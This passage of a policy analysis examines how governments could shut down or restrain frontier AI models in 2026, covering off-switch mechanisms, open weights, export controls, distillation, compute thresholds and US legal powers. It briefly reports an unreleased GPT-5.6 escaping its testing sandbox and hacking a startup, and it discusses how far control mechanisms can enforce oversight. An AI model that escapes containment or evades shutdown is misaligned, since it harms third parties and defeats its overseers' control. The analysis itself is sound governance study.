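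A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Some agreement would happen by luck, since both raters often chose the top level. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. They agreed on 71.4 per cent of the mechanisms, and Ansari's published result implies that chance alone would have produced 38.8 per cent:

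(0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53.

Ansari's headline figure is higher, at 0.74, because it uses a version of kappa that gives small disagreements little weight. On a four-level scale, it counts a one-level disagreement a ninth as much as a three-level one, and both disagreements were of one level. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have reduced the simple figure to about 0.3 if chance agreement had stayed the same. The second rater was stricter both times, about the signing of automated agents' actions and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, but Ansari kept the more generous ratings. If the second rater was right, thirteen mechanisms are deployable today instead of fifteen, which would not change the general picture.

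Ansari assesses the off-switch against four kinds of opponent (the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who retrains or adapts it), each at three levels of capability. Of these twelve cases, the off-switch is adequate in two, partly effective in five, inadequate in two and irrelevant in three. Across all seven enforcement mechanisms, 57 cases are relevant, and the mechanisms are adequate in 15 of them, or about a quarter.

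None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the servers, logs and staff, so it can misreport which model is running or ignore a request to turn it off.

### Copies beyond recall

If the model had been open-weight, Lutnick would have had no one to write to who could switch it off. One of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier models in that series. The US government could press American clouds to stop selling access to an open-weight model, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, because a local copy needs no login or permission from the developer. Anyone running the weights on rented chips could also continue, unless the provider discovered which model it was.

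An open-weight model would be as hard to repair as to withdraw. Anthropic ended the dispute over Fable 5 partly by adding a classifier on its own servers, which applied to every user's requests at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better classifier but can't make anyone install it. Ansari adds that controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's account checks, can still work after further training has removed the model's own safeguards, but only while the user stays with that company. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability as Anthropic's.

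Closed models pose a similar problem if someone steals the weights, because one copy of a large model may need a cluster of only sixteen H100s. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware, which Ansari's ratings do not cover. The authorities would have to find the machine running a private copy before they could turn it off.

### Models that have not left the laboratory

Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it. The June order left Anthropic's American employees free to work with both models but excluded their foreign colleagues. Rozenshtein pointed out that these colleagues might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce let the foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

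A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026 an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where staff were testing it, and hacked a technology startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Removing the model from a cloud company's catalogue would not have prevented this. A host could have stopped it by disconnecting the machines, but it would have needed to know what was happening and which of OpenAI's many rented machines were involved. Google DeepMind and xAI have no major outside host.

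Two members of Congress, one from each party, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Like the June letter, such an order would go to the developer. That makes sense for internal use, since the developer knows where its unreleased models are running, but the government would depend on the developer to report honestly what it was running and whether it had stopped. The European Union's AI Act already covers most internal use of AI systems, but Ansari finds that how it applies to running models in practice has not been worked out.

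### What a shutdown costs its users

Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, or 432 hours. A business service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be offline for less than nine hours a year:

365 × 24 × 0.001 = 8.76 hours.

The suspension used up almost fifty years of that allowance. Users suffered less than this suggests, because the model had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. If the government withdrew a model that companies had relied on for a year, or all of a developer's models at once, far more work would stop.

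Changing to another model is not always simple. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for forgotten connections, such as a sales tool or automated agent that switches to the newest model by itself. Before sending the work to a replacement, a company might have to test it again, check its promises to customers about their data, and satisfy its industry's regulators. American companies had to do all this even if they had no foreign staff.

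Some of the people who lost access were defending computer systems. Axios reported that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. The repair also had a lasting drawback, because the new classifier, as Anthropic acknowledges, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

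## How far does a shortage of chips hold back training?

In January 2025 Heim and Huang doubted that export controls could stop a single important training run, and the evidence since then partly supports them. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, yet on some measures their best models are only months behind the American ones. These companies have also begun to run short of computing power in ways their customers notice.

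### Signs of a shortage

Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had outrun its computing power. From 15 November, DeepSeek's users faced limits on how much they could chat with its model, according to Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). Both companies had trained a good model but were struggling to serve it, much as Heim and Huang predicted. DeepSeek's limits began four days before the American rule on foreign rentals took effect, so the rule itself can't have caused them.

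There is less evidence about training. Caixin reports that new models are coming out more slowly and that several Chinese companies are looking for growth in applications instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two of the companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, and the rental rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

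These sources are anonymous. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast for a complete cut-off, whereas the November rule still allows small rentals without a licence. One source attributed part of Z.ai's delay to American safeguards against copying, which are unrelated to chips. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai has made up for some of the missing hardware with better engineering.

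### Measuring the gap

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares general performance, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

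A small difference in scores can hide a larger difference in reliability. Suppose the best American model answers 80 per cent of a test correctly and a Chinese model does 6 per cent worse:

80 × 0.94 = 75.2 per cent.

The American model gets 20 per cent of the answers wrong and the Chinese model gets 24.8 per cent wrong, which is nearly a quarter more mistakes. On an easy test the scores would be closer still, because both models would be near the maximum.

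Harder and more specialised tests have shown bigger differences. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to write a complete working attack that exploits a given software weakness (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, 2026).

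Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures the gap in time, by asking how long the best open-weight models take to match the closed ones at cyberattacks. Its estimate in July was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds a newer case. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three simulated computer networks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, a lag of four or five months. (Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has stronger models than Mythos 5.)

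| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General performance, Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| General performance, China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| Cyberattack test, Kimi K3 against top US models | July 2026 | 32.2 against 76.2 per cent |
| Cyberattacks, best open-weight against best closed models | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| The same comparison | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

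Kimi K3's poor score is compatible with a gap of a few months. American models made some of their largest gains on these tasks in spring 2026, so a competitor half a year behind could still be without similar gains. Time is probably the more useful measure for chip policy, because it indicates how long an American advantage lasts. The gap may now widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

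### Is the chip shortage to blame?

The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during four years of tightening export controls. That could mean the controls failed, or that they kept China from catching up completely. We can't tell which, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so they had more compute than the controls were meant to allow.

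The shortage is one of several possible explanations for the gap between American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say that American laboratories spend heavily on compute to get the best possible performance, while Chinese ones accept somewhat weaker models in exchange for efficiency. On this account, part of the gap is a choice. But a company with few chips has little alternative to being efficient, so the shortage may have led to that choice.

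Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Having so many developers might explain why the gap between the two countries is so small, since a good idea at one Chinese company can help the others improve. The drawback is that they have to divide a limited national supply of chips among themselves.

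The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. If American laboratories hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than any in the table. The AISI figures compare open models with closed ones, so a strong American open-weight model would narrow the measured gap, while a Chinese model whose developer kept the weights would not.

### Learning from a rival's answers

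A Chinese developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its own model on an American model's answers. No chips or weights cross the border, and the American company has already done the compute-intensive training.

The final step can be very cheap. As an illustration, assume a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and that its own model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the output and four to work out the corrections:

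6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The 760 or so H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a licence perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second:

(1.2 × 10²¹) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 4,000 seconds, or a little over an hour.

A developer needs a capable model to start from, and building one takes far more compute than an hour's work with a few hundred chips. But an export rule written to prevent large training runs has little effect on that hour's work.

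The American developer is in a much better position to interfere. It can look for accounts that send unusually many questions, close them, and show less of its model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to stop distillation, and the Business Times' sources say this has slowed Chinese development. If they are right, restricting access to one company's model has held back another company's training, a connection missing from the argument that deployment can be controlled and training cannot.

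Distillation safeguards also make chip controls more effective. A company that can no longer train on another model's answers has to generate its own training data and run more experiments, and it needs chips for both. Both pressures increased in late 2026, so if Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The same model for less compute

Developers learn to produce a given capability with less compute by improving model design, training methods and data. This is called algorithmic progress, and Barnett collects estimates of its speed that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold a year.

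Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that efficiency improves by a constant factor, *g*, every year. The number of years until the same capability needs only 10²⁵ FLOP is:

log 10 ÷ log *g*.

At sixfold a year, that is 1 ÷ 0.778, or about 1.3 years. The table gives results for the other rates and for two smaller amounts of compute. The smallest is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

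| Efficiency gain per year | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Each column corresponds to a limit that someone has set or proposed. BIS's rental limit puts today's 10²⁶ models out of reach, but would no longer do so after a tenfold gain in efficiency, because 760 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in just over a year. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen H100s is the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored. (In practice sixteen H100s have too little memory to train a very large model by ordinary methods, which would delay the dates in the last column.)

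Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A government could keep lowering its compute threshold, but it would then have to monitor more and smaller clusters. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would no longer work. Training spread over many sites could weaken thresholds further, because each site might look too small to matter. Barnett therefore expects governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They might interview researchers regularly about their work, but this would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

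The range from 3 to 60 is wide enough to change the policy. Governments would have to revise a threshold after a couple of years at the low end and after about seven months at the high end.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where the gains come from. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is:

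12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

That is below Barnett's entire range. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret.

The small scale of Patel and Han's experiment probably matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little for small training runs but much more for large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If so, an experiment like Patel and Han's would underestimate progress at the frontier, and a small cluster would benefit less from new methods than the table above assumes.

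There are signs that progress has recently accelerated. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

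### Anthropic's figures

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

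A run of that size is within reach of a large Chinese company. Before the November rule, Tencent had agreed to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan. Each performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of the rated speed:

15,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.35 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 7.4 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 86 days.

A single rental contract therefore gave Tencent enough compute to train, within three months, a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models. To do so, Tencent would also have needed methods as good as Anthropic's, which Anthropic believes are more efficient than its competitors'.

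backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since untracked clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. Another user of the forum, Vladimir Nesov, is less alarmed. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. An equally good model would then still need:

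(3 × 10²⁶) ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ FLOP.

Those are guesses, but other evidence suggests that the biggest runs are still very big. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the top seven models. However, the database has no figure for about half of its notable models, and Anthropic's announcement shows that outside estimates can be too high.

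The disclosure also affects where to set a threshold. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss highly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who want to raise Europe's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The recommendations respond to different problems, and no single threshold can solve both for long. The reason to raise a fixed threshold is that it covers more ordinary models as companies build larger clusters, but improving methods also reduce the compute that dangerous models need, so a higher threshold could miss them.

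### Efficiency helps the leader too

A more efficient training method can leave a developer with few chips as far behind as before. Suppose one developer has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and another has enough for only 10²⁵, and both adopt a method that is ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now match what the larger one did before. But the larger developer can now produce a model that would previously have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. If the method works better at large scale, as in Davidson's example, the larger developer's lead grows.

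A chip shortage can therefore preserve an American lead over China no matter how fast the methods improve. But it does not address Barnett's concern, because the smaller developer will still eventually be able to build a dangerous model.

This reasoning allows a rough check on whether the chip shortage is large enough to explain the gap. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the combined growth is:

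4.3 × 6 ≈ 26-fold a year.

A lag of four months then corresponds to a factor of 26^(4/12), or about 3, and a lag of seven months to a factor of about 7. Rhodium Group expects that, without further controls, the United States will have 6 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. The shortage is about the right size to account for the whole gap. But if the largest training runs have stopped growing, as Anthropic's figures might suggest, the same lags correspond to factors of only about 1.8 and 2.8. Chinese developers would then be doing better than would be expected from their supply of chips, perhaps because of distillation. The calculation also compares national totals, but how much compute one company can put into one model is what matters.

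### Research needs chips as well

Better methods come from experiments, which also use chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to AI, but puts AI's share below half because Anthropic had reason to expand its research compute at the same time.

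Tadepalli's calculation uses a simple model of research by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour can be human or AI, and neither input is much use without the other. Applied to the two countries, the formula shows what a shortage might do. Assume that Chinese researchers are as numerous and as good as American ones but have a sixth of the compute. Their rate of progress, relative to the American rate, would be:

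(1/6)^0.45 ≈ 0.45.

If stricter controls halved China's compute, to a twelfth, the figure would fall to about 0.33, and Chinese research would slow by roughly a quarter. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, and Chinese companies can also read published American research, which could reduce the slowdown. Still, a chip shortage too mild to prevent a final training run could slow the experiments that make the next one better. Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between releases is consistent with this.

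Some proposals for slowing AI at home rely on the same effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move much of the compute away from research that makes models more capable. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research and 19 per cent to serve customers. They estimate that capping this research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. The cap would apply to experiments of every size, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping each run below 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

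### When training consists of running the model

Training and deployment were easiest to tell apart when a developer pretrained a model once and then released it. Reinforcement learning has made the distinction less clear, because the model generates many attempts at a problem during training, which are then scored and used to adjust its weights. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. A developer can run it on chips that are good at inference but poor value for pretraining, such as the H20s that Nvidia sold to China. The developer can also spread the work over separate clusters, because the attempts don't depend on one another. A control aimed at large, tightly connected clusters would therefore interfere less with this kind of training than with pretraining.

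Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions, so small differences may not mean much. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

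The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist sees the same influence in the pace of progress (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning rather than of AI systems helping with research.

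Models can also use extra inference after training, by working for longer on each problem. This makes a shortage of chips more painful, since every difficult question takes up more of them. But chips are also getting better at the work. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold:

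4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8.

Each unit of rated compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. American export rules measure chips by their rated processing power, so the same limit now allows more inference.

Inside a laboratory, this inference can feed directly into the next model. Larsen and Dean's example has a separate entry for customer usage that the company later trains on. Barnett worries that a model good enough at AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, with no new training run for a regulator to notice. A laboratory using such a model would still need chips for its automated researchers and their experiments. A cloud provider that reduced the laboratory's supply of computing power would slow this work at once, even if the provider could not tell which jobs counted as training.

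## Could any government stop a company from training at home?

American export law applies when chips, software or technology go to a foreign country or a foreign person. A US company that trains a model in Texas, on chips it bought in the United States, sends nothing abroad. The June 2026 order to Anthropic affected work inside the country only by shutting out the company's foreign staff. To stop Americans from training a model at home, the government would have to use another law, aimed at either the developer or its suppliers of computing power.

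### Powers that a president already has

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two relevant powers, one of which is to demand information from industry. President Biden used that power to impose reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) groups these duties under four headings: give notice of a frontier training run, describe the company's security, report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreigners, and share the results of safety tests. The order therefore covered owners of chips as well as developers. But it required only reports, so a developer could send in its notice and start training without waiting for a reply.

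In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later. A future president could restore the reporting requirement with a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

The Act's other power lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other customers' orders and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, that it is essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot reasonably be met another way. Advanced AI chips might well qualify. The government could then, in theory, order a cloud company to give its chips to a defence project, and any training run on them would have to stop. This is the nearest thing in American law to a domestic power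 over compute, and it would bind the supplier. But Congress wrote it to get things made for the military, so a developer could argue in court that stopping a civilian project was an improper use of the power.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government block transactions by a developer or a supplier outright once the president has declared an emergency. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers relied on this law. An American developer with foreign shareholders might meet the property condition, but the government would still have to explain how a training run in Texas was a foreign threat. It could perhaps argue that a foreign state was about to steal the weights. In February 2026 the Supreme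 Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that it would not readily accept another new use of the law.

The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 also expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, advance clearance or permits for developing or distributing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The order instead provides for the government to review powerful models before their public release, when the developer already has the weights. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for this review, but the final version allows 30, after objections from the industry, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

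Ten days after signing that order, the same administration used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's models. The disclaimer is therefore a poor guide to what the administration will do in an emergency. Officials still had to find a foreign person to base the requirement on.

### Reporting duties and compute thresholds

Several American states and the European Union have passed laws about frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, is the source for the details on California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the source for those on Illinois.

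| Law | Applies from | Main duties of a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
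| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |

All four laws bind the developer, but none requires it to get permission before training. A New York court can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

California and New York count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers:

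10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days.

It would pass the European threshold within a month but would need more than nine months to pass the American one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the main duties in the American state laws may not apply to them.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice can arrive during training. The developer may then argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission's strongest sanctions are a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (or €15 million if that is higher) and an order to withdraw the model from the European market. A company in Texas could comply with a withdrawal order by giving up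 its European customers and still keep the model and the chips.

California's SB 1047 would have regulated companies that supply compute. It would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, doesn't put these duties on cloud companies.

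### Bills to block a model

Congress is now considering stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act (a draft by three House members), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model.

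None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a quick change of direction. In June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

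Approval before release is a control on deployment, so Barnett's argument for acting earlier applies in full. By the time the regulator refused approval, the model would already exist.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants governments to act before training starts. Developers would first have to replace the notice they gave under the 2023 order with a risk assessment arguing that the planned run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station has to. Later, they could have to apply for approval, as for a rocket launch or a dangerous biological experiment. Regulators would halt any run that broke the rules and could penalise both the developer and the data centre.

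To find undeclared runs, Belfield suggests regular usage reports from the largest data centres and an idea from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can solve the puzzle in time, but one that is secretly training a model may not. The auditor learns that the chip is busy, but not what it is calculating.

A developer might still prefer to stay outside the scheme, so Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of leading chips only if it submits to the rules. A new international agency would certify each country's regulations, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" a country without a certificate could not import the best chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to run than the controls on nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers,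 while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59.

Conditional access would use a chokepoint to enforce domestic law, which none of the statutes above does. The seller would only have to check whether the buyer was on the regulator's list, not judge whether a training run was safe. Foundries already make a similar check for approved chip designers.

The condition would work slowly on an established company, though, as any refusal of new chips would, so the regulator would also need the power to halt training runs directly. Google designs its own chips, so the condition would have to cover its orders at TSMC. In the United States, the whole arrangement would need a new statute.

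Belfield is frank about one assumption, which is that frontier training will keep getting bigger. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the paper expects that runs 10,000 times as large will be possible by 2030. Steady growth at that rate would mean, by 2026:

10,000^(3/7) ≈ 52 times GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 47 times as much as GPT-4 and almost exactly on this path. Most of the year's Claude models took less than five times as much as GPT-4. A scheme designed for a few gigantic runs would catch a developer training at Astra's scale but could miss one training at the scale of those Claude models. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or distributed training broke the link between size and capability.

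### Foreign denial and domestic rules

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that compute governance suits foreign policy much better than regulation at home. He thinks the chip controls on China worked reasonably well, though they will stop working if China builds its own industry. Those controls aim to keep computing power from a rival. A government does not aim to do this to its own economy, and Ball thinks it would be "senseless" to try.

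A monitor inside each chip might instead detect a forbidden calculation, even if the user was running an open-weight model on a private machine. Ball considers this too risky because the monitor would be a security hole that the government had ordered every American company to install, and at worst a means of spying on all AI use. Chinese hackers have already broken into American telephone networks partly through the wiretapping systems that US law requires. People could also avoid the monitor by switching to consumer hardware.

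Ball also objects to compute thresholds. A fixed FLOP threshold covers more companies, and smaller ones, every year, while the first reasoning models fell below thresholds that lawmakers had written before anyone knew about such models. Developers now change their models almost every week, so it is hard to say which version a rule covers. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. Developers could choose to join a government-authorised private certification body and in return would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

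The first objection has a good answer. Belfield's condition would apply to perhaps five or ten of the world's richest companies, not ration chips across the economy. Each of these companies does a frontier training run once or twice a year, and any of them could get its chips by complying. Regulators could begin with notices, cloud records and inspections, so the proposal does not depend on monitors inside chips. Belfield uses thresholds to decide whom to examine, and tests to judge danger. California and New York have gone some way towards Ball's alternative by adding a test of the company's revenue.

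Ball's conclusion is more convincing for a different reason. The United States needs control of chips to influence a Chinese developer because it can't give that developer orders. An American developer has offices, executives and bank accounts within reach of American courts, so once Congress passes a law against certain training runs, a judge can enforce it without involving Nvidia. Control of compute would still help to find a hidden run, or to stop one if the developer ignored the judge.

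Ball accepts one domestic use of compute policy, which is for the government to speed up permits for large data centres if their owners agree to strict cybersecurity. This has the same form as Belfield's bargain, but the offer is faster permits instead of chips. The added security could help prevent theft of the model weights stored there.

### Which governments have the chips on their territory?

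A state can also act through the data centres in its territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that the United States has authority over most leading developers and the EU controls a market they want to sell in. A country with neither advantage may have no leverage over these developers except through the chips in its local data centres.

To find out which countries had them, they went through the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each "region", a group of linked data centres near a city. The table sorts the 39 places with at least one region by the best chip on offer.

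| Best chip for rent | Places |
|---|---|
| H100 (2023) | United States, Netherlands |
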